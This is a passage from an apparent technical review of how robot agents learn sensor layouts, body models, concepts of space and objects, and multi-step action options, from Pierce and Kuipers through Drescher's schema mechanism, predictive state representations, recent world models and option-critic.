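The agent then fills in the missing parts of some ready-made control formulas to produce behaviours. One moves the robot until the reading reaches a target value. Another drives the robot forward and turns it slightly whenever the reading drifts, so that it follows the wall. These behaviours end at particular places, such as corners, so the agent can represent a continuous room as a list of places and the behaviours that lead between them. On one tour, with a person choosing the behaviours, the agent recorded 12 distinct places and recognised a corner when it returned. The agent then has the start of a map, but not yet a general concept of space.

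Pierce and Kuipers still supplied a good deal:

- a world that stays still unless the robot moves, and a robot that stops the moment its motors do;
- sensors without noise, and motors whose effects are roughly proportional to the command;
- the operations that generate candidate quantities, and the control formulas;
- the schedule of random driving, and the thresholds that decide what counts as similar or predictable.

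The operations are probably the most important item on this list. Looking for a local minimum suits a ring of distance sensors in a room with walls, and Pierce and Kuipers expected the sliding camera to need additional operations. In the previous section's terms, the operations are ways of learning rather than facts about a room, but someone chose them with a particular kind of robot in mind.

The method also failed in two fairly ordinary rooms. In a room only half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides of the ring gave similar readings. No layout in fewer than four dimensions fitted the data, and the agent found three basic actions instead of two. In a circular room, it identified turning and advancing correctly but found nothing it could control, because a robot driving straight beside a curved wall doesn't stay the same distance from it for long. Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, who were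 by then working on physical robots, later described the 1997 work in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH* as solving "a very restricted version of this problem".

### Measuring what two sensors have in common

The distance d₁ only recognises a relationship between sensors whose readings are close in value. If one sensor always reads 1 minus what another reads, an agent could work out either from the other, yet d₁ may be large. In 2006 Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani, in *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Actions Grounded in Sensorimotor Perceptions*, replaced it with the information distance:

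d(X, Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)

Here H(X|Y) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about X's reading once the agent knows Y's. If two sensors each read 0 half the time and 1 half the time, each has 1 bit of uncertainty on its own.

- If they always agree, knowing one leaves no uncertainty about the other, and the distance is 0 + 0 = 0 bits.
- If they disagree 11 per cent of the time, the remaining uncertainty in each direction is −0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89, or about 0.5 bits, and the distance is about 1 bit.
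- If they are independent, knowing one says nothing about the other, and the distance is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

Two sensors that always disagree are also at distance 0, which d₁ gets wrong. The measure is sensitive to noise, since sensors that agree 89 per cent of the time are already halfway to being unrelated. A dead sensor, one that never changes, has no uncertainty, so its distance from one of these working sensors is 1 bit, which is oddly less than the distance between two independent working sensors. Olsson and colleagues sort each sensor's readings into ten bins and keep adjusting the boundaries so that each bin holds about the same number of recent readings. This makes working sensors comparable with each other but doesn't help with dead ones.

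Olsson and colleagues tried the method on a real robot, Sony's dog-like AIBO, which sat facing two cluttered desks and moved its head at random. The agent received the camera image as 100 unlabelled numbers, 20 times a second for five minutes. It recovered the layout of the pixels when they formed a square, a circle or a cross, although the map could be rotated or mirrored. They scored each map by averaging the differences between the mapped and true distances for every pair of sensors, on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps of the three layouts scored between 0.051 and 0.075, compared with a reported 0.52 for random maps.

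That last figure looks too high. The average distance between two random points in a square of side 1 is 0.52, while the average difference between two such distances is nearer 0.3. The reconstructions are good either way. The method also worked, with a score of 0.061, when some pixels reported only red, others only green and others only blue.

The agent then learned what its two neck motors did. It made each of eight head movements 50 times and stored the average pattern of motion across the image that followed each movement. To test this, a projector moved a picture across the wall in front of the robot, and the agent had to choose the head movement whose stored pattern best matched the motion it saw. It chose correctly 75 to 80 per cent of the time from two camera frames and 90 to 94 per cent from ten, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

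How much a robot can learn about its sensors also depends on its surroundings. In earlier work by the same group, a robot was surrounded only by vertical stripes. All the pixels in a column gave identical readings, so the agent could not tell that they were in different places. Its map improved once the robot moved to a more normal environment.

### Learning a model of the whole body

A robot can also learn how its parts fit together and use that to plan its movements. In 2006, engineers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that did this and could recover from damage. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its body, but its program did not specify how its eight limb segments were arranged.

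The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A search program then found 15 candidate bodies that tilted in roughly the same way in a physics simulator. Next, the robot looked for a movement that would make the 15 candidates tilt as differently as possible, since its result would rule out the most candidates. After 16 movements, it used the best candidate to work out a way of walking in the simulator, then walked that way in reality.

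In 30 trials, this method found the correct body plan 13 times, compared with 7 and 8 times for two versions that chose their movements at random. The engineers then removed the lower part of one leg. Starting from the best earlier model, the agent estimated the length of the damaged leg, which was 9.7 centimetres, with an average error of 2.2 centimetres. The random versions had average errors of 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres. With a model of the damaged body, the robot found a new gait and kept moving forward.

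The choice of movements clearly helped, though even the better method got the body plan wrong more than half the time. The engineers also made the injury easier to find by letting the agent change the sizes of the limbs in its model, but not their arrangement, after the damage. The search therefore already covered the right kind of injury, but none of the candidate models would have fitted a jammed motor.

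Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Diverse Robots by Inferring Jacobian Fields with Deep Networks*, which *Nature* published in 2025, do without a list of limbs. Their network looks at a picture of a robot and predicts, for every point in the space it occupies, how far that point will move if each motor command changes slightly. These sensitivities form a matrix called the Jacobian, J:

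δx = J(x, I) δu

Here I is the picture, δu is the change in the commands and δx is the resulting movement of the point x. Suppose a fingertip moves 2 millimetres to the right for each unit of the first command and 1 millimetre up for each unit of the second. To move it 4 millimetres right and 3 up, the controller raises the first command by 2 units and the second by 3. On a real robot the commands interact and the matrix changes with posture, so the controller recalculates the command changes about 12 times a second.

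To train the network, a robot carries out random commands for two to three hours in front of 12 cameras. Existing software measures how each part of the image moved from one picture to the next. The network receives the picture from one camera and the change in commands, and predicts the movement that another camera recorded. After training, a single camera is enough to control the robot. This is useful for a soft hand that, according to MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself*, contains no sensors.

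Li and colleagues used the same method on four very different robots:

| Robot | Separate controls | Cost | Average error in predicted motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft 3D-printed hand, driven by air | 15 | about $300 | 1.2 pixels |
| Allegro hand, rigid, with four fingers | 16 | over $15,000 | 1.3 pixels |
| Soft wrist-like platform | 4 | about $1,200 | 3.6 pixels |
| Poppy Ergo Jr, a hobby arm with loose joints | 6 | $270 | 6.8 pixels |

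The network learned without labels which command moves which part. In use, it brought the joints of the Allegro hand to within 3 degrees of their targets, and the tip of the hobby arm to within 6 millimetres on average. People supplied these targets by steering the robot through each task on video, and the controller reproduced the movement.

Li and colleagues also glued a rod carrying 350 grams of weights to the soft wrist, which made it tilt even at rest. Without retraining, the system still reached its target, with an error of 7.3 millimetres. This tested a changed load rather than damage, because every part still worked. The model's accuracy may not fully explain this result, because a controller that observes the robot after each small step can correct for a somewhat inaccurate model, as long as the model gets the direction of each movement about right.

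In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) aim to have a robot learn from much less data. Their system uses brief raw video to learn a model of the robot's shape and how its motors move it. The robot can then try out movements in this simulation before making them. Popular Science's *Like babies and dancers, this robot learns from studying itself* reports that their arm can adapt to damage by watching itself move. This makes it a closer successor to the Cornell robot than Li and colleagues' system is.

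### Delayed effects

These methods work best when a command has an immediate effect. Pierce and Kuipers give the example of a robot that can turn and advance, but whose ring of distance sensors always points the same way. Turning changes none of its readings, but it determines which way the robot will next advance. The agent would discover that it can move in two directions across the room, but would find no single command for either. It would need to learn "turn, then advance" as one action, which their method could not do.

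Information distance has a similar weakness if an agent compares only readings from the same moment. When one sensor repeats what another showed a second earlier, and the signal changes quickly, the two sensors look unrelated. An agent can instead compare the readings at many delays, but Olsson and colleagues found that this took a lot of computation when they used it to measure motion.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem during training by waiting for the robot to settle before they take each picture. This is sensible for soft materials, which keep deforming for a while after a command. But the resulting model describes only where the robot ends up and not how it gets there, so it would be of limited use for throwing a ball.

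### Many motors

The AIBO experiment used two motors with three speeds each, which gives eight combinations besides standing still. The agent spent about 25 seconds on each combination. The Allegro hand has 16 motors, so three speeds for each would give 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, combinations. Trying each one for 25 seconds would take about 34 years. Olsson and colleagues also point out that some combinations could damage the robot.

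Li and colleagues needed only a few hours for the same number of motors because they assume that the effects of small commands add together. Once the network has learned what each command does on its own in a given posture, it can predict what any small combination will do. Pierce and Kuipers made much the same assumption. The assumption tends to fail on contact, since a finger that touches a table stops moving however much the command increases. Li and colleagues accept that their system would need a sense of touch for delicate work with objects. They also expect trouble with walking robots, because a camera may not show whether a foot is on the ground.

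### Changes that the agent did not cause

When the projector moved a picture across the wall, the AIBO's camera received much the same signal as when its head turned, so the images alone could not identify the cause. Pierce and Kuipers avoided this problem by letting only the robot move. Olsson and colleagues repeated each movement many times and averaged the results, but warned that moving objects in front of the robot would seriously disturb the measurements. Li and colleagues' training software finds the robot in each picture by looking for what moved, which works as long as nothing else in view moves.

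An agent can learn which signals its motors affect by comparing what happens when it acts with what happens when it doesn't. Suppose one patch of the image changes in 90 per cent of the moments just after a motor command and in 10 per cent of other moments. Another patch, which shows a television, changes 60 per cent of the time in both cases. The difference is 80 percentage points for the first patch and zero for the second, so the agent can attribute changes in the first patch to its own movement and ignore the television.

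This comparison works only if other things move independently of the robot. A person who steps back whenever the arm swings would pass the test, and so would the arm's shadow. Its reflection would pass too, which is useful if the robot is meant to learn its shape from a mirror, as Hu and colleagues' robot did, according to Columbia Engineering. The test also doesn't separate the body from whatever is attached to it. When the gripper holds a tomato can, the two move together, so the agent has no reason to treat the can as a separate object until it lets go.

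## How can an agent form concepts of space and objects?

When the gripper lets go of the tomato can, the can stays put and the arm moves away. To describe this as an object in a place, the agent needs a concept of place that doesn't depend on what is there, and a concept of a thing that continues to exist when no sensor responds to it. Researchers have tried to derive both from sensorimotor contingencies, which are regularities in how sensor signals change when the agent acts. Some are specific to one kind of object, such as the way the image of a cube changes as a camera moves around it. Others hold whatever the camera is pointing at, and an agent can use these to learn about space.

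### Space as the set of changes an agent can undo

*A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues, 2018) traces this idea to an 1895 essay by the mathematician Henri Poincaré. He imagined a mind that knows only its sensations and its own movements. Sometimes its sensations change although it has not moved. If a lamp has shifted to the left, turning the eyes left brings back the earlier image, but if the lamp has turned from white to red, no movement brings it back. Poincaré called the changes that movement can cancel "displacements" and thought the notion of space begins with them.

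Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, turned this into a procedure that a simulated organism can carry out without knowing what its inputs and outputs mean:

1. The agent keeps still while the environment changes, and ignores any sensor whose reading stays the same. Such sensors measure the agent's own body, like the joint angles of an arm.
2. It makes small random movements while the environment keeps still, and counts the independent ways in which the remaining readings vary. This number is m.
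3. It keeps still again while the environment changes, and counts the same thing. This number is e.
4. It moves while the environment also changes, which gives b.

The number of dimensions in which the agent can cancel a change is then

d = m + e − b.

A kind of change that both the agent and the environment can produce adds one to m and one to e, but only one to b, so subtracting b from m + e gives the number of kinds of change they share.

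For example, a sensor on a rail faces a light that can move along a parallel track and change colour. The sensor outputs two numbers, which depend on the light's colour and on its position relative to the sensor. Moving the sensor varies only the relative position, so m = 1. Changes in the light can vary both position and colour, so e = 2. Moving the sensor and changing the light together adds no new kind of variation, so b = 2 and d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The agent has found one spatial dimension, and colour is not part of it. It doesn't need to know which number is which, because all three counts would be the same if the wiring replaced the two numbers with their sum and difference.

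The organisms in the 2003 simulations had several eyes on a jointed arm, in a three-dimensional space with a few lamps. An eye in such a space can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so the expected answer is 6.

| Organism | Agent moves (m) | Environment changes (e) | Both (b) | Changes it can cancel (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two eyes, three lamps of fixed brightness | 12 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
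| Four eyes with a pupil reflex, five lamps of varying brightness | 24 | 19 | 37 | 6 |
| Four eyes with pupils the agent controls, the same five lamps | 28 | 20 | 41 | 7 |

In the first row, the two eyes can each move in six ways, which makes 12, and the three lamps have three coordinates each, which makes 9. In the second row, five lamps, each with three coordinates and a brightness, would make 20, but the reflex keeps the total light in each eye constant, so the organism cannot detect when all the lamps brighten in proportion.

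The last organism gets 7 because it can cancel a general dimming by opening its pupils. The procedure counts whatever the agent can compensate for, including brightness if it has the right muscles. The sensor on the rail would also find two "spatial" dimensions if it could turn a coloured filter. An agent could still separate brightness from movement by checking whether order matters. Turning and then advancing leads to a different place from advancing and then turning, whereas opening the pupils before or after a movement gives the same result.

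These counts are hard to estimate reliably from data. Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms* reimplements the experiment, and its documented example for the first organism gives 10, 5 and 11, which yields 4 dimensions instead of 6. Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, who invented the procedure, acknowledge in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors* that their original way of estimating m needed unrealistically high accuracy, and they offer a more stable one.

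Philipona and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rat's head with eyes, ears and whiskers. Random mixtures turned its 90 sensor signals into 300 inputs and the agent's 300 outputs into 16 controls. The agent found m = 14 rather than 16, because each eye's pupil and eyelid both only change how much light gets in. With nine lights, e was 27 and b was 35, which gives 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. The agent also worked out motor commands that produce the six kinds of compensable change. These commands moved the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands had moved the head, eyes and lids without coordination. Each command still mixed shifting with turning, and the researchers hoped to separate the two by testing how the order of movements affects the result.

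Laflaquière and colleagues addressed another weakness, the count's reliance on tiny movements. Sensor readings vary along straight lines only if the agent hardly moves. With larger movements, the lines curve and seem to fill extra dimensions. Their simulated head had two eyes and could rotate but not change position, and three lights moved on a sphere around it. The correct count was 9 + 6 − 12 = 3, for the head's three rotations, which matches the dimensions of ordinary space only by coincidence. The standard method worked for movements of a millionth of a degree but had largely failed by a tenth of a degree. A method that allows for curvature, combined with movements chosen to vary the readings more evenly, worked up to about a tenth of a degree. Laflaquière and colleagues call that reasonable for a robot, but it is far smaller than an ordinary glance.

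### The same shift in different scenes

*Space as an invention of biological organisms* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2013) avoids the restriction to tiny movements. Its simplest agent is a tray in which a muscle slides a single light sensor from side to side. The agent receives the brightness and a signal from the muscle, but no information that the muscle signal is related to position.

Suppose an agent's muscle signals 1 to 5 go with brightnesses 7, 2, 9, 4 and 6. After the scene shifts, the same signals go with 3, 7, 2, 9 and 4. The agent looks for equal brightnesses before and after the shift and pairs the muscle signals that went with them: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 5. If a different scene shifts by the same amount, the agent finds the same pairing even though the brightnesses are different. The pairing therefore describes the shift rather than the scene, and it is roughly what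 physicists call a rigid displacement.

Terekhov and O'Regan then simulated a two-dimensional version with nine light sensors on a movable retina, and it learned 8,281 such pairings. It could use them to recognise the same displacement in a circle, a square, a triangle and a star, and to distinguish a circle that had moved from one that had also stretched. It could recognise that two routes led to the same place by applying pairings in sequence.

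The agent's concept of space still depended on its body. Its retina could slide but not rotate, so it treated position as spatial but orientation as a property of the object, like colour. Terekhov and O'Regan also describe an agent whose world consists only of sounds. It forms the same kind of pairings for changes in pitch, although nothing in its world moves. Different worlds can therefore lead an agent to the same concept, so an agent cannot tell from the concept alone which world it is in. Terekhov and O'Regan suggest that physical space might therefore not exist at all, which goes well beyond the evidence.

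In these experiments the scene mostly shifts as a whole, so an agent that has learned to compensate for its own movement still has no reason to divide the scene into a can, a bottle and a table. Philipona and colleagues described extracting objects as their ultimate goal, but had not achieved it.

### A rule for something out of sight

*A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* (Drescher, 1987) addressed objects more directly. Drescher wanted a program to repeat some of the steps by which, according to Piaget, an infant learns that hidden things still exist. The finished version, the schema mechanism, appeared in his 1991 book *Made-Up Minds*. It controls a simulated infant with a hand and an eye in a small grid world. The infant's sensors produce "items" that are either on or off. One item, for example, is on when something touches the left side of the hand.

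A schema in this program is a rule with a context, an action and a result, such as "if there is something in view just left of the hand, moving the hand left leads to a touch". The program has to discover such rules without knowing which of its many items matter. Looking for results that reliably follow an action would miss this rule, because moving the hand left usually doesn't lead to a touch.

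Drescher's solution, marginal attribution, works in two stages. The program first compares how often an item turns on after an action with how often it turns on otherwise. If a touch follows 2 per cent of leftward movements but occurs at 0.2 per cent of other moments, the movement makes it ten times as likely. The program then creates the rule "moving left leads to a touch", even though it is wrong 98 per cent of the time. In the second stage, the program looks for items that were on when the rule worked and off when it failed. If the rule works 90 per cent of the time when something is in view just left of the hand, the program adds that item to the rule as a context. It can add further conditions one at a time, so it never has to test every combination.

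Some rules stay unreliable however many conditions the program tries. Reaching behind a box leads to a touch only if the can is there, but the infant's sensors show the same thing either way, so no combination of current readings can predict the result. The program may detect, though, that the rule's successes come in runs. Cans tend to stay where they are, so a reach that has just worked will probably work again.

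At this point the program creates a synthetic item, a new on-off variable that stands for whatever unknown condition makes the rule work. It switches the item on when the rule succeeds and off when it fails. It also learns how long the condition usually lasts and which other events go with it. If the infant sees the can roll behind the box, the program can then switch the item on before the infant has reached for the can. The item now amounts to "there is something to touch behind the box", and it can stay on while the infant looks somewhere else.

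Drescher's synthetic items extend the agent's ontology, because they are not logical combinations of its existing elements. But the program reproduced only the early milestones of the infant's concept of objects. Synthetic items begin as claims about particular actions in particular places, and an agent needs more than these to conclude that the can that disappeared on the left is the same one that later came out on the right. The program also relied on conditions in its world lasting for a while, and on a designer who had already divided the infant's experience into items.

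In *Schema Learning*, Holmes and Isbell later extended the mechanism to sensors with more than two values and improved how it tracks hidden conditions. The extended version predicted the next observation much better than the original, and about as well as the method described next.

### Describing the present by predictions

Engineers usually deal with hidden conditions by giving the agent a list of possible world states and having it estimate how likely each one is. This list is part of the ontology the engineers supply. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) proposed a representation that consists only of predictions about what the agent would observe if it took certain actions.

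They call each such question a test. The test a₁o₁a₂o₂ is the question of how likely the agent is to observe o₁ after taking action a₁, and then o₂ after taking action a₂. For the can behind the box, a test might be "if I push the box aside and then look, will I see red?" A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of every other test, so the agent needs no other information about its past.

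Their example is a row of five positions. The action "float" moves the agent one step left or right at random, and at either end the agent stays where it is half the time. The action "reset" takes it to the rightmost position. The agent observes 1 if it resets when already in the rightmost position, and 0 otherwise.

Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to produce a 1. After one float, the probability falls to 0.5. It is still 0.5 after two floats, because the agent may have left the reset position and come back, or never have left. The probability is 0.375 after three or four floats and 0.3125 after five or six, and it approaches 0.2 as the floats continue. An agent that remembers only its last ten steps cannot get these probabilities exactly right, since after eleven floats it no longer remembers when it last reset.

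The agent can solve the problem with two tests, without the idea of five positions in a row. The first test is whether a reset now would produce a 1, and the second is whether a float followed by a reset would. Just after a reset, the probabilities of a 1 are 1 and 0.5. After one float they are 0.5 and 0.5, after two they are 0.5 and 0.375, and so on. Each number of floats since the reset gives a different pair, so the pair determines how many floats there have been and therefore what the next pair will be.

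Littman and colleagues proved that if a world has a finite number n of hidden states, an agent needs at most n tests, even if it can only combine their probabilities by weighting and adding them. Each test has one probability for each hidden state, which makes a list of n numbers. At most n such lists can be independent, and every other list is a weighted sum of those. The float-reset world needs five tests under this restriction. The two-test solution has to combine its predictions in a more complicated way than a weighted sum.

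This makes precise Sutton's demand that an agent should be able to check its own knowledge, because the agent can check any of its predictions by carrying out the test. It also clarifies Drescher's program, in which a synthetic item is roughly the answer to a one-step test, such as "if I reach behind the box, will I touch something?" However, the proof constructs the tests from a complete model of the hidden states, which the agent lacks. Littman and colleagues left open the question of how an agent could learn the right tests. The predictions also aren't grouped by object, so the tests that concern the can are mixed in with all the others.

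### Why a pile of pictures is not enough

The impossibility result mentioned earlier, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019, shows that a network needs labels or some further assumption to find separate properties, such as position, colour and size, in images. Many researchers had hoped that compressing a large number of images would be enough.

The can on the table provides an example. Let a be its position and b the brightness of the room, measured so that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the other. Now define two other quantities:

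u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

These are also independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Anyone who knows u and v can work out a and b, so the two pairs contain the same information. But neither u nor v is a property that a person would recognise. For example, if the can moves from a = 1 to a = 2 while b stays at 1, u rises from 1.41 to 2.12 and v from 0 to 0.71. More images don't help to choose between the pairs, because both account for every image equally well.

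When the factors follow bell curves, this scrambling is a rotation of the axes. Locatello and colleagues proved that a similar scrambling exists for any set of two or more independent factors that vary continuously. They also trained more than 12,000 models using the main methods of the time. The random starting point and the settings often affected the result more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify, without labels, which models had separated the factors well.

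The theorem applies to unordered images and a learner with no helpful bias. The order of frames in a video adds information, as would a suitable assumption about how images arise. An agent may also do well with u and v, which contain the same information as a and b, but they are a disadvantage when something changes. If the agent has learned to grasp the can in a bright room and the light fails, only one variable changes in the description that uses a and b. In the other description, both u and v change, which affects everything the agent has learned about grasping.

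### What an agent gains from knowing its own actions

In the same year, Hugo Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved a related result about actions. Under the definition they used, a representation is well separated if each kind of transformation of the world, such as moving a ball sideways, changes only its own part of the representation. They showed that still images cannot guarantee such a representation, because the same images can come from worlds that behave differently.

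In one world, repeating the command "right" moves a ball from square A to B, C, D and back to A. In another, it moves the ball from A to C, B, D and back to A. A collection of still pictures would be identical in both worlds. People find the second world absurd because they have an inductive bias that things move to neighbouring squares. An agent without this bias has to observe what the ball does after each command to tell the worlds apart. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained networks on a picture, an action and the next picture, the networks could learn a representation in which horizontal and vertical movements affected different parts of the representation.

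Knowing the action also helps with the can in the changing light. If one command pushes the can and another works a lamp, each command changes only one of a and b, but both u and v. An agent that prefers descriptions in which each action changes as little as possible will choose a and b. The choice depends on the agent's commands, though. If one command pushed the can while brightening the lamp and another pushed it while dimming the lamp, the same agent would choose u and v.

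Researchers in causal representation learning try to state exactly when such a method succeeds. They treat the agent's actions as interventions, which change some variables from outside and leave others alone. Phillip Lippe and colleagues' BISCUIT (2023) is a method for an agent that knows what action it took but not which variables the action affected. For each variable, the method learns a switch that is on only when the agent has interacted with that variable. In a simulated kitchen, the agent received images and the location of each action in the image. It learned separate variables for the states of objects such as the stove, the microwave and the cabinet, and where in the image an action would affect each one.

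Lippe and colleagues proved that the method finds the true variables under several assumptions:

- each image contains enough information to work out every variable;
- variables influence one another only from one time step to the next;
- for each variable, the effect of the agent's action comes down to whether or not an interaction took place;
- no two variables share the same pattern of interactions;
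- an interaction makes enough of a difference to how the variable behaves.

Even then, the agent finds the variables in an arbitrary order and on its own scales. One variable may increase as the cabinet opens, but nothing identifies it as describing the cabinet.

Several of these assumptions fail on the robot arm's table. A can and its label always move together, so they form one variable, which is probably what the agent needs. Contact is a more serious problem, because a can that pushes a bottle affects it almost at once. The most restrictive assumption is that images reveal everything, which rules out the can behind the box. Drescher's program and predictive state representations were designed to handle hidden things, but they started from readings that were already simple. The method that starts from pixels and has a proof assumes that nothing is hidden.

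### What recent world models have learned

A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from an action. Recent world models learn from pixels on a much larger scale, but most have no proof of what concepts they form. Researchers have to test for these concepts by experiment, and accurate predictions are not sufficient evidence of them. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the paths of planets, and it did so accurately. When they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the law that best fitted them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had learned to predict orbits without using anything like a general concept of force. However, it learned only from observation and could not act.

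A system that only watches can nevertheless learn something that resembles the infant's concept of a persistent object. Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) studied V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns from video by predicting missing parts. It predicts a learned internal description of each missing part rather than its pixels. They showed it pairs of videos in which one was impossible, for instance because an object vanished behind a screen, and used its prediction error as a measure of surprise. On one standard set of such videos, its error was higher for the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs, while models that predicted pixels were close to chance. A version trained on only a week of video still did better than chance.

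This weakens the claim that an agent has to act to learn that objects persist. It doesn't contradict Locatello and colleagues' theorem, because video has an order in time, the network's design is itself an inductive bias, and a model can register that something has vanished without having a separate variable for each object.

Actions still matter for relating objects to the agent's own body. To build V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, Meta's researchers trained a network on more than a million hours of video, then trained a predictor on up to 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and its movements. Given a picture of the goal, the resulting model could plan how to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. It inferred directions less reliably. The model was not given the camera's position, so it had to infer from the image which way a command would move the gripper.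 When the researchers moved the camera, the inferred directions rotated too, and they tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked. By Poincaré's standard, this model has not fully separated the layout of space from its own point of view.

Dreamer 4, a 2025 world model for the video game Minecraft, provides some evidence that a model can learn a good deal about how a world looks and changes by watching, and then needs comparatively little experience to learn what its own commands do there. Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained it on about 2,500 hours of video of people playing the game. When they included the players' actions for only 100 of those hours, the model still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when they included all of them. Much of this ability carried over to parts of the game for which the model had seen video but no actions. However,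 the players were pursuing human goals, so the recordings already contained plenty of useful behaviour.

*LeWorldModel* (2026), by Lucas Maes and colleagues, is closer to an agent that starts with only its own signals. It learns from pixels and actions in small simulated worlds, without a pretrained vision network or rewards. It compresses each picture into a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list from the current one and the action. The model could make this prediction very easy, without learning anything about the pictures, by giving them all the same list. To prevent this, training also requires the lists, taken together, to spread out in a bell curve in every direction.

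Maes and colleagues then found that, in a task where the agent pushes a block, simple formulas could recover the positions of the pusher and the block from the model's lists of numbers, although nobody had trained it to represent either. The model's prediction error also rose more when an object suddenly jumped to another place than when it changed colour, which is some evidence that the model has a concept of movement and not just of images. The model did comparatively badly in the simplest world, two rooms joined by a door. Maes and colleagues suspect that this world varies in too few ways for the lists to spread out as the second rule requires.

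That rule also causes the same problem as with u and v. A bell curve that is equally wide in every direction looks the same after any rotation, and the predictor can adjust to the rotated numbers, so training doesn't encourage the model to keep the block's position in one number and its angle in another. The model's numbers do contain this information, but to extract it the researchers had to decide which properties to look for and fit a formula to the correct answers.

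## How can an agent build its own repertoire of actions?

A robot arm that can represent the can's position still has to send out one set of joint angles after another, and putting the can in the bin may take hundreds of them. Designers usually shorten this sequence by programming motions such as "pick" or "sweep". An agent without these has to build its own motions, and Pierce and Kuipers' method could not build even "turn, then advance".

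Reinforcement learning researchers call such a motion an option, a term that Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a skill that runs over many steps and has its own policy and stopping condition. Some methods learn options from the reward for a task, while others learn without a task by looking for skills that have distinguishable effects. In Sutton's more recent OaK architecture, the agent has a task reward but also sets its own subgoals.

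### Planning with options

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, define an option as a triple (I, π, β):

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the agent can start the option;
- π, the policy, chooses actions while the option runs;
- β, the termination function, gives the probability that the option stops in each state the agent reaches.

*Constructing Temporal Abstractions Autonomously in Reinforcement Learning* (Bacon and Precup, 2018) gives the example of a robot that moves forward until it reaches its charger, provided there is no obstacle. The initiation set I contains the states without an obstacle, the policy π always chooses "forward", and the termination probability β is 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere. A single motor command is also an option, one that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between commands and longer skills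 in the same way.

Suppose the arm has four motor commands and needs 40 of them in the right order. There are 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible sequences. If the arm instead has four options (reach, grasp, carry and release) that each last about ten steps, there are only 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four options. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because a good planner doesn't try every sequence. It stores an estimate of each state's value, which is the future reward that state leads to, and improves these estimates step by step.

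Options help with this kind of planning too, as long as the agent has a model of each one. The model has two parts. The first, r(s, o), is the discounted reward that the agent can expect while option o runs from state s. The second, p(s′ | s, o), is the probability that the option stops in state s′, discounted for the time it takes to get there. The planner then updates the value of s by choosing the best option:

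V(s) ← max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) uses a small grid with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and its best route takes 12 steps to the doorway and 6 more to the goal. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the doorway has a value of 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, because the agent doesn't discount the reward from its next step. An option that follows this route to the doorway receives no reward on the way, and its model gives the doorway a discounted probability of 0.99¹², or about 0.886. The start therefore has a value of 0.886 × 0.951, or about 0.843. The planner can compute this in one update, whereas with single steps the value would have to pass back through twelve cells.

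### Learning options from the task reward

Researchers understand fairly well how an agent can learn models of the options it has and plan with them. Finding good options is harder. Many early methods looked for bottlenecks, such as doorways, and taught the agent to reach them. Bacon and Precup object that these methods need a great deal of data, often including a map of which states connect to which, and that they build in the designer's idea of a useful skill.

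Option-critic has no subgoals. It starts with a fixed number of random options and adjusts all of them, along with the policy that chooses between them, to increase the ordinary return for the task:

ρ = E[ G₀ | s₀, ω₀ ]

This is the return G₀ the agent expects when it starts in state s₀ with option ω₀. If an action within an option leads to a higher return, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it in that state. To learn when to stop an option, the agent compares Q(s, ω), the value of continuing with option ω, with V(s), the value it expects from choosing an option again. If continuing is worth 5 and choosing again is worth 6, the option becomes more likely to stop in state s.

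Bacon and colleagues first tested this in a grid with four rooms, where a third of the agent's moves failed and sent it to a random neighbouring cell. After 1,000 attempts to reach one goal, they moved the goal to another room. Agents with four or eight learned options recovered faster than agents that learned only single steps. The options were also more likely to stop near doorways, although the agent wasn't told that doorways mattered.

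They then gave the agent eight options in each of four Atari games, and it learned to play all four from pixels. It outscored DQN, a well-known agent that chooses single actions, in Asterix and the submarine game Seaquest. (The 2016 paper also lists Zaxxon, while the 2018 article lists Ms. Pac-Man instead.) When the agent had only two options in Seaquest, it used one mostly for going up to get oxygen and the other for going down. Bacon and Precup suggest that the current option acted as a simple memory that kept the agent heading for the surface.

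The main problem is that options tend to get shorter as the agent improves, until they are hardly more than single actions. If the agent always chooses the option with the highest value, continuing an option (Q) can never be worth more than choosing afresh (V), so training can only make options stop sooner. The task reward doesn't discourage this, because the best return with options is never higher than the best return with single actions. In the Atari games, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the value of continuing, so that the agent would stay with an option that was nearly as good as the best one.

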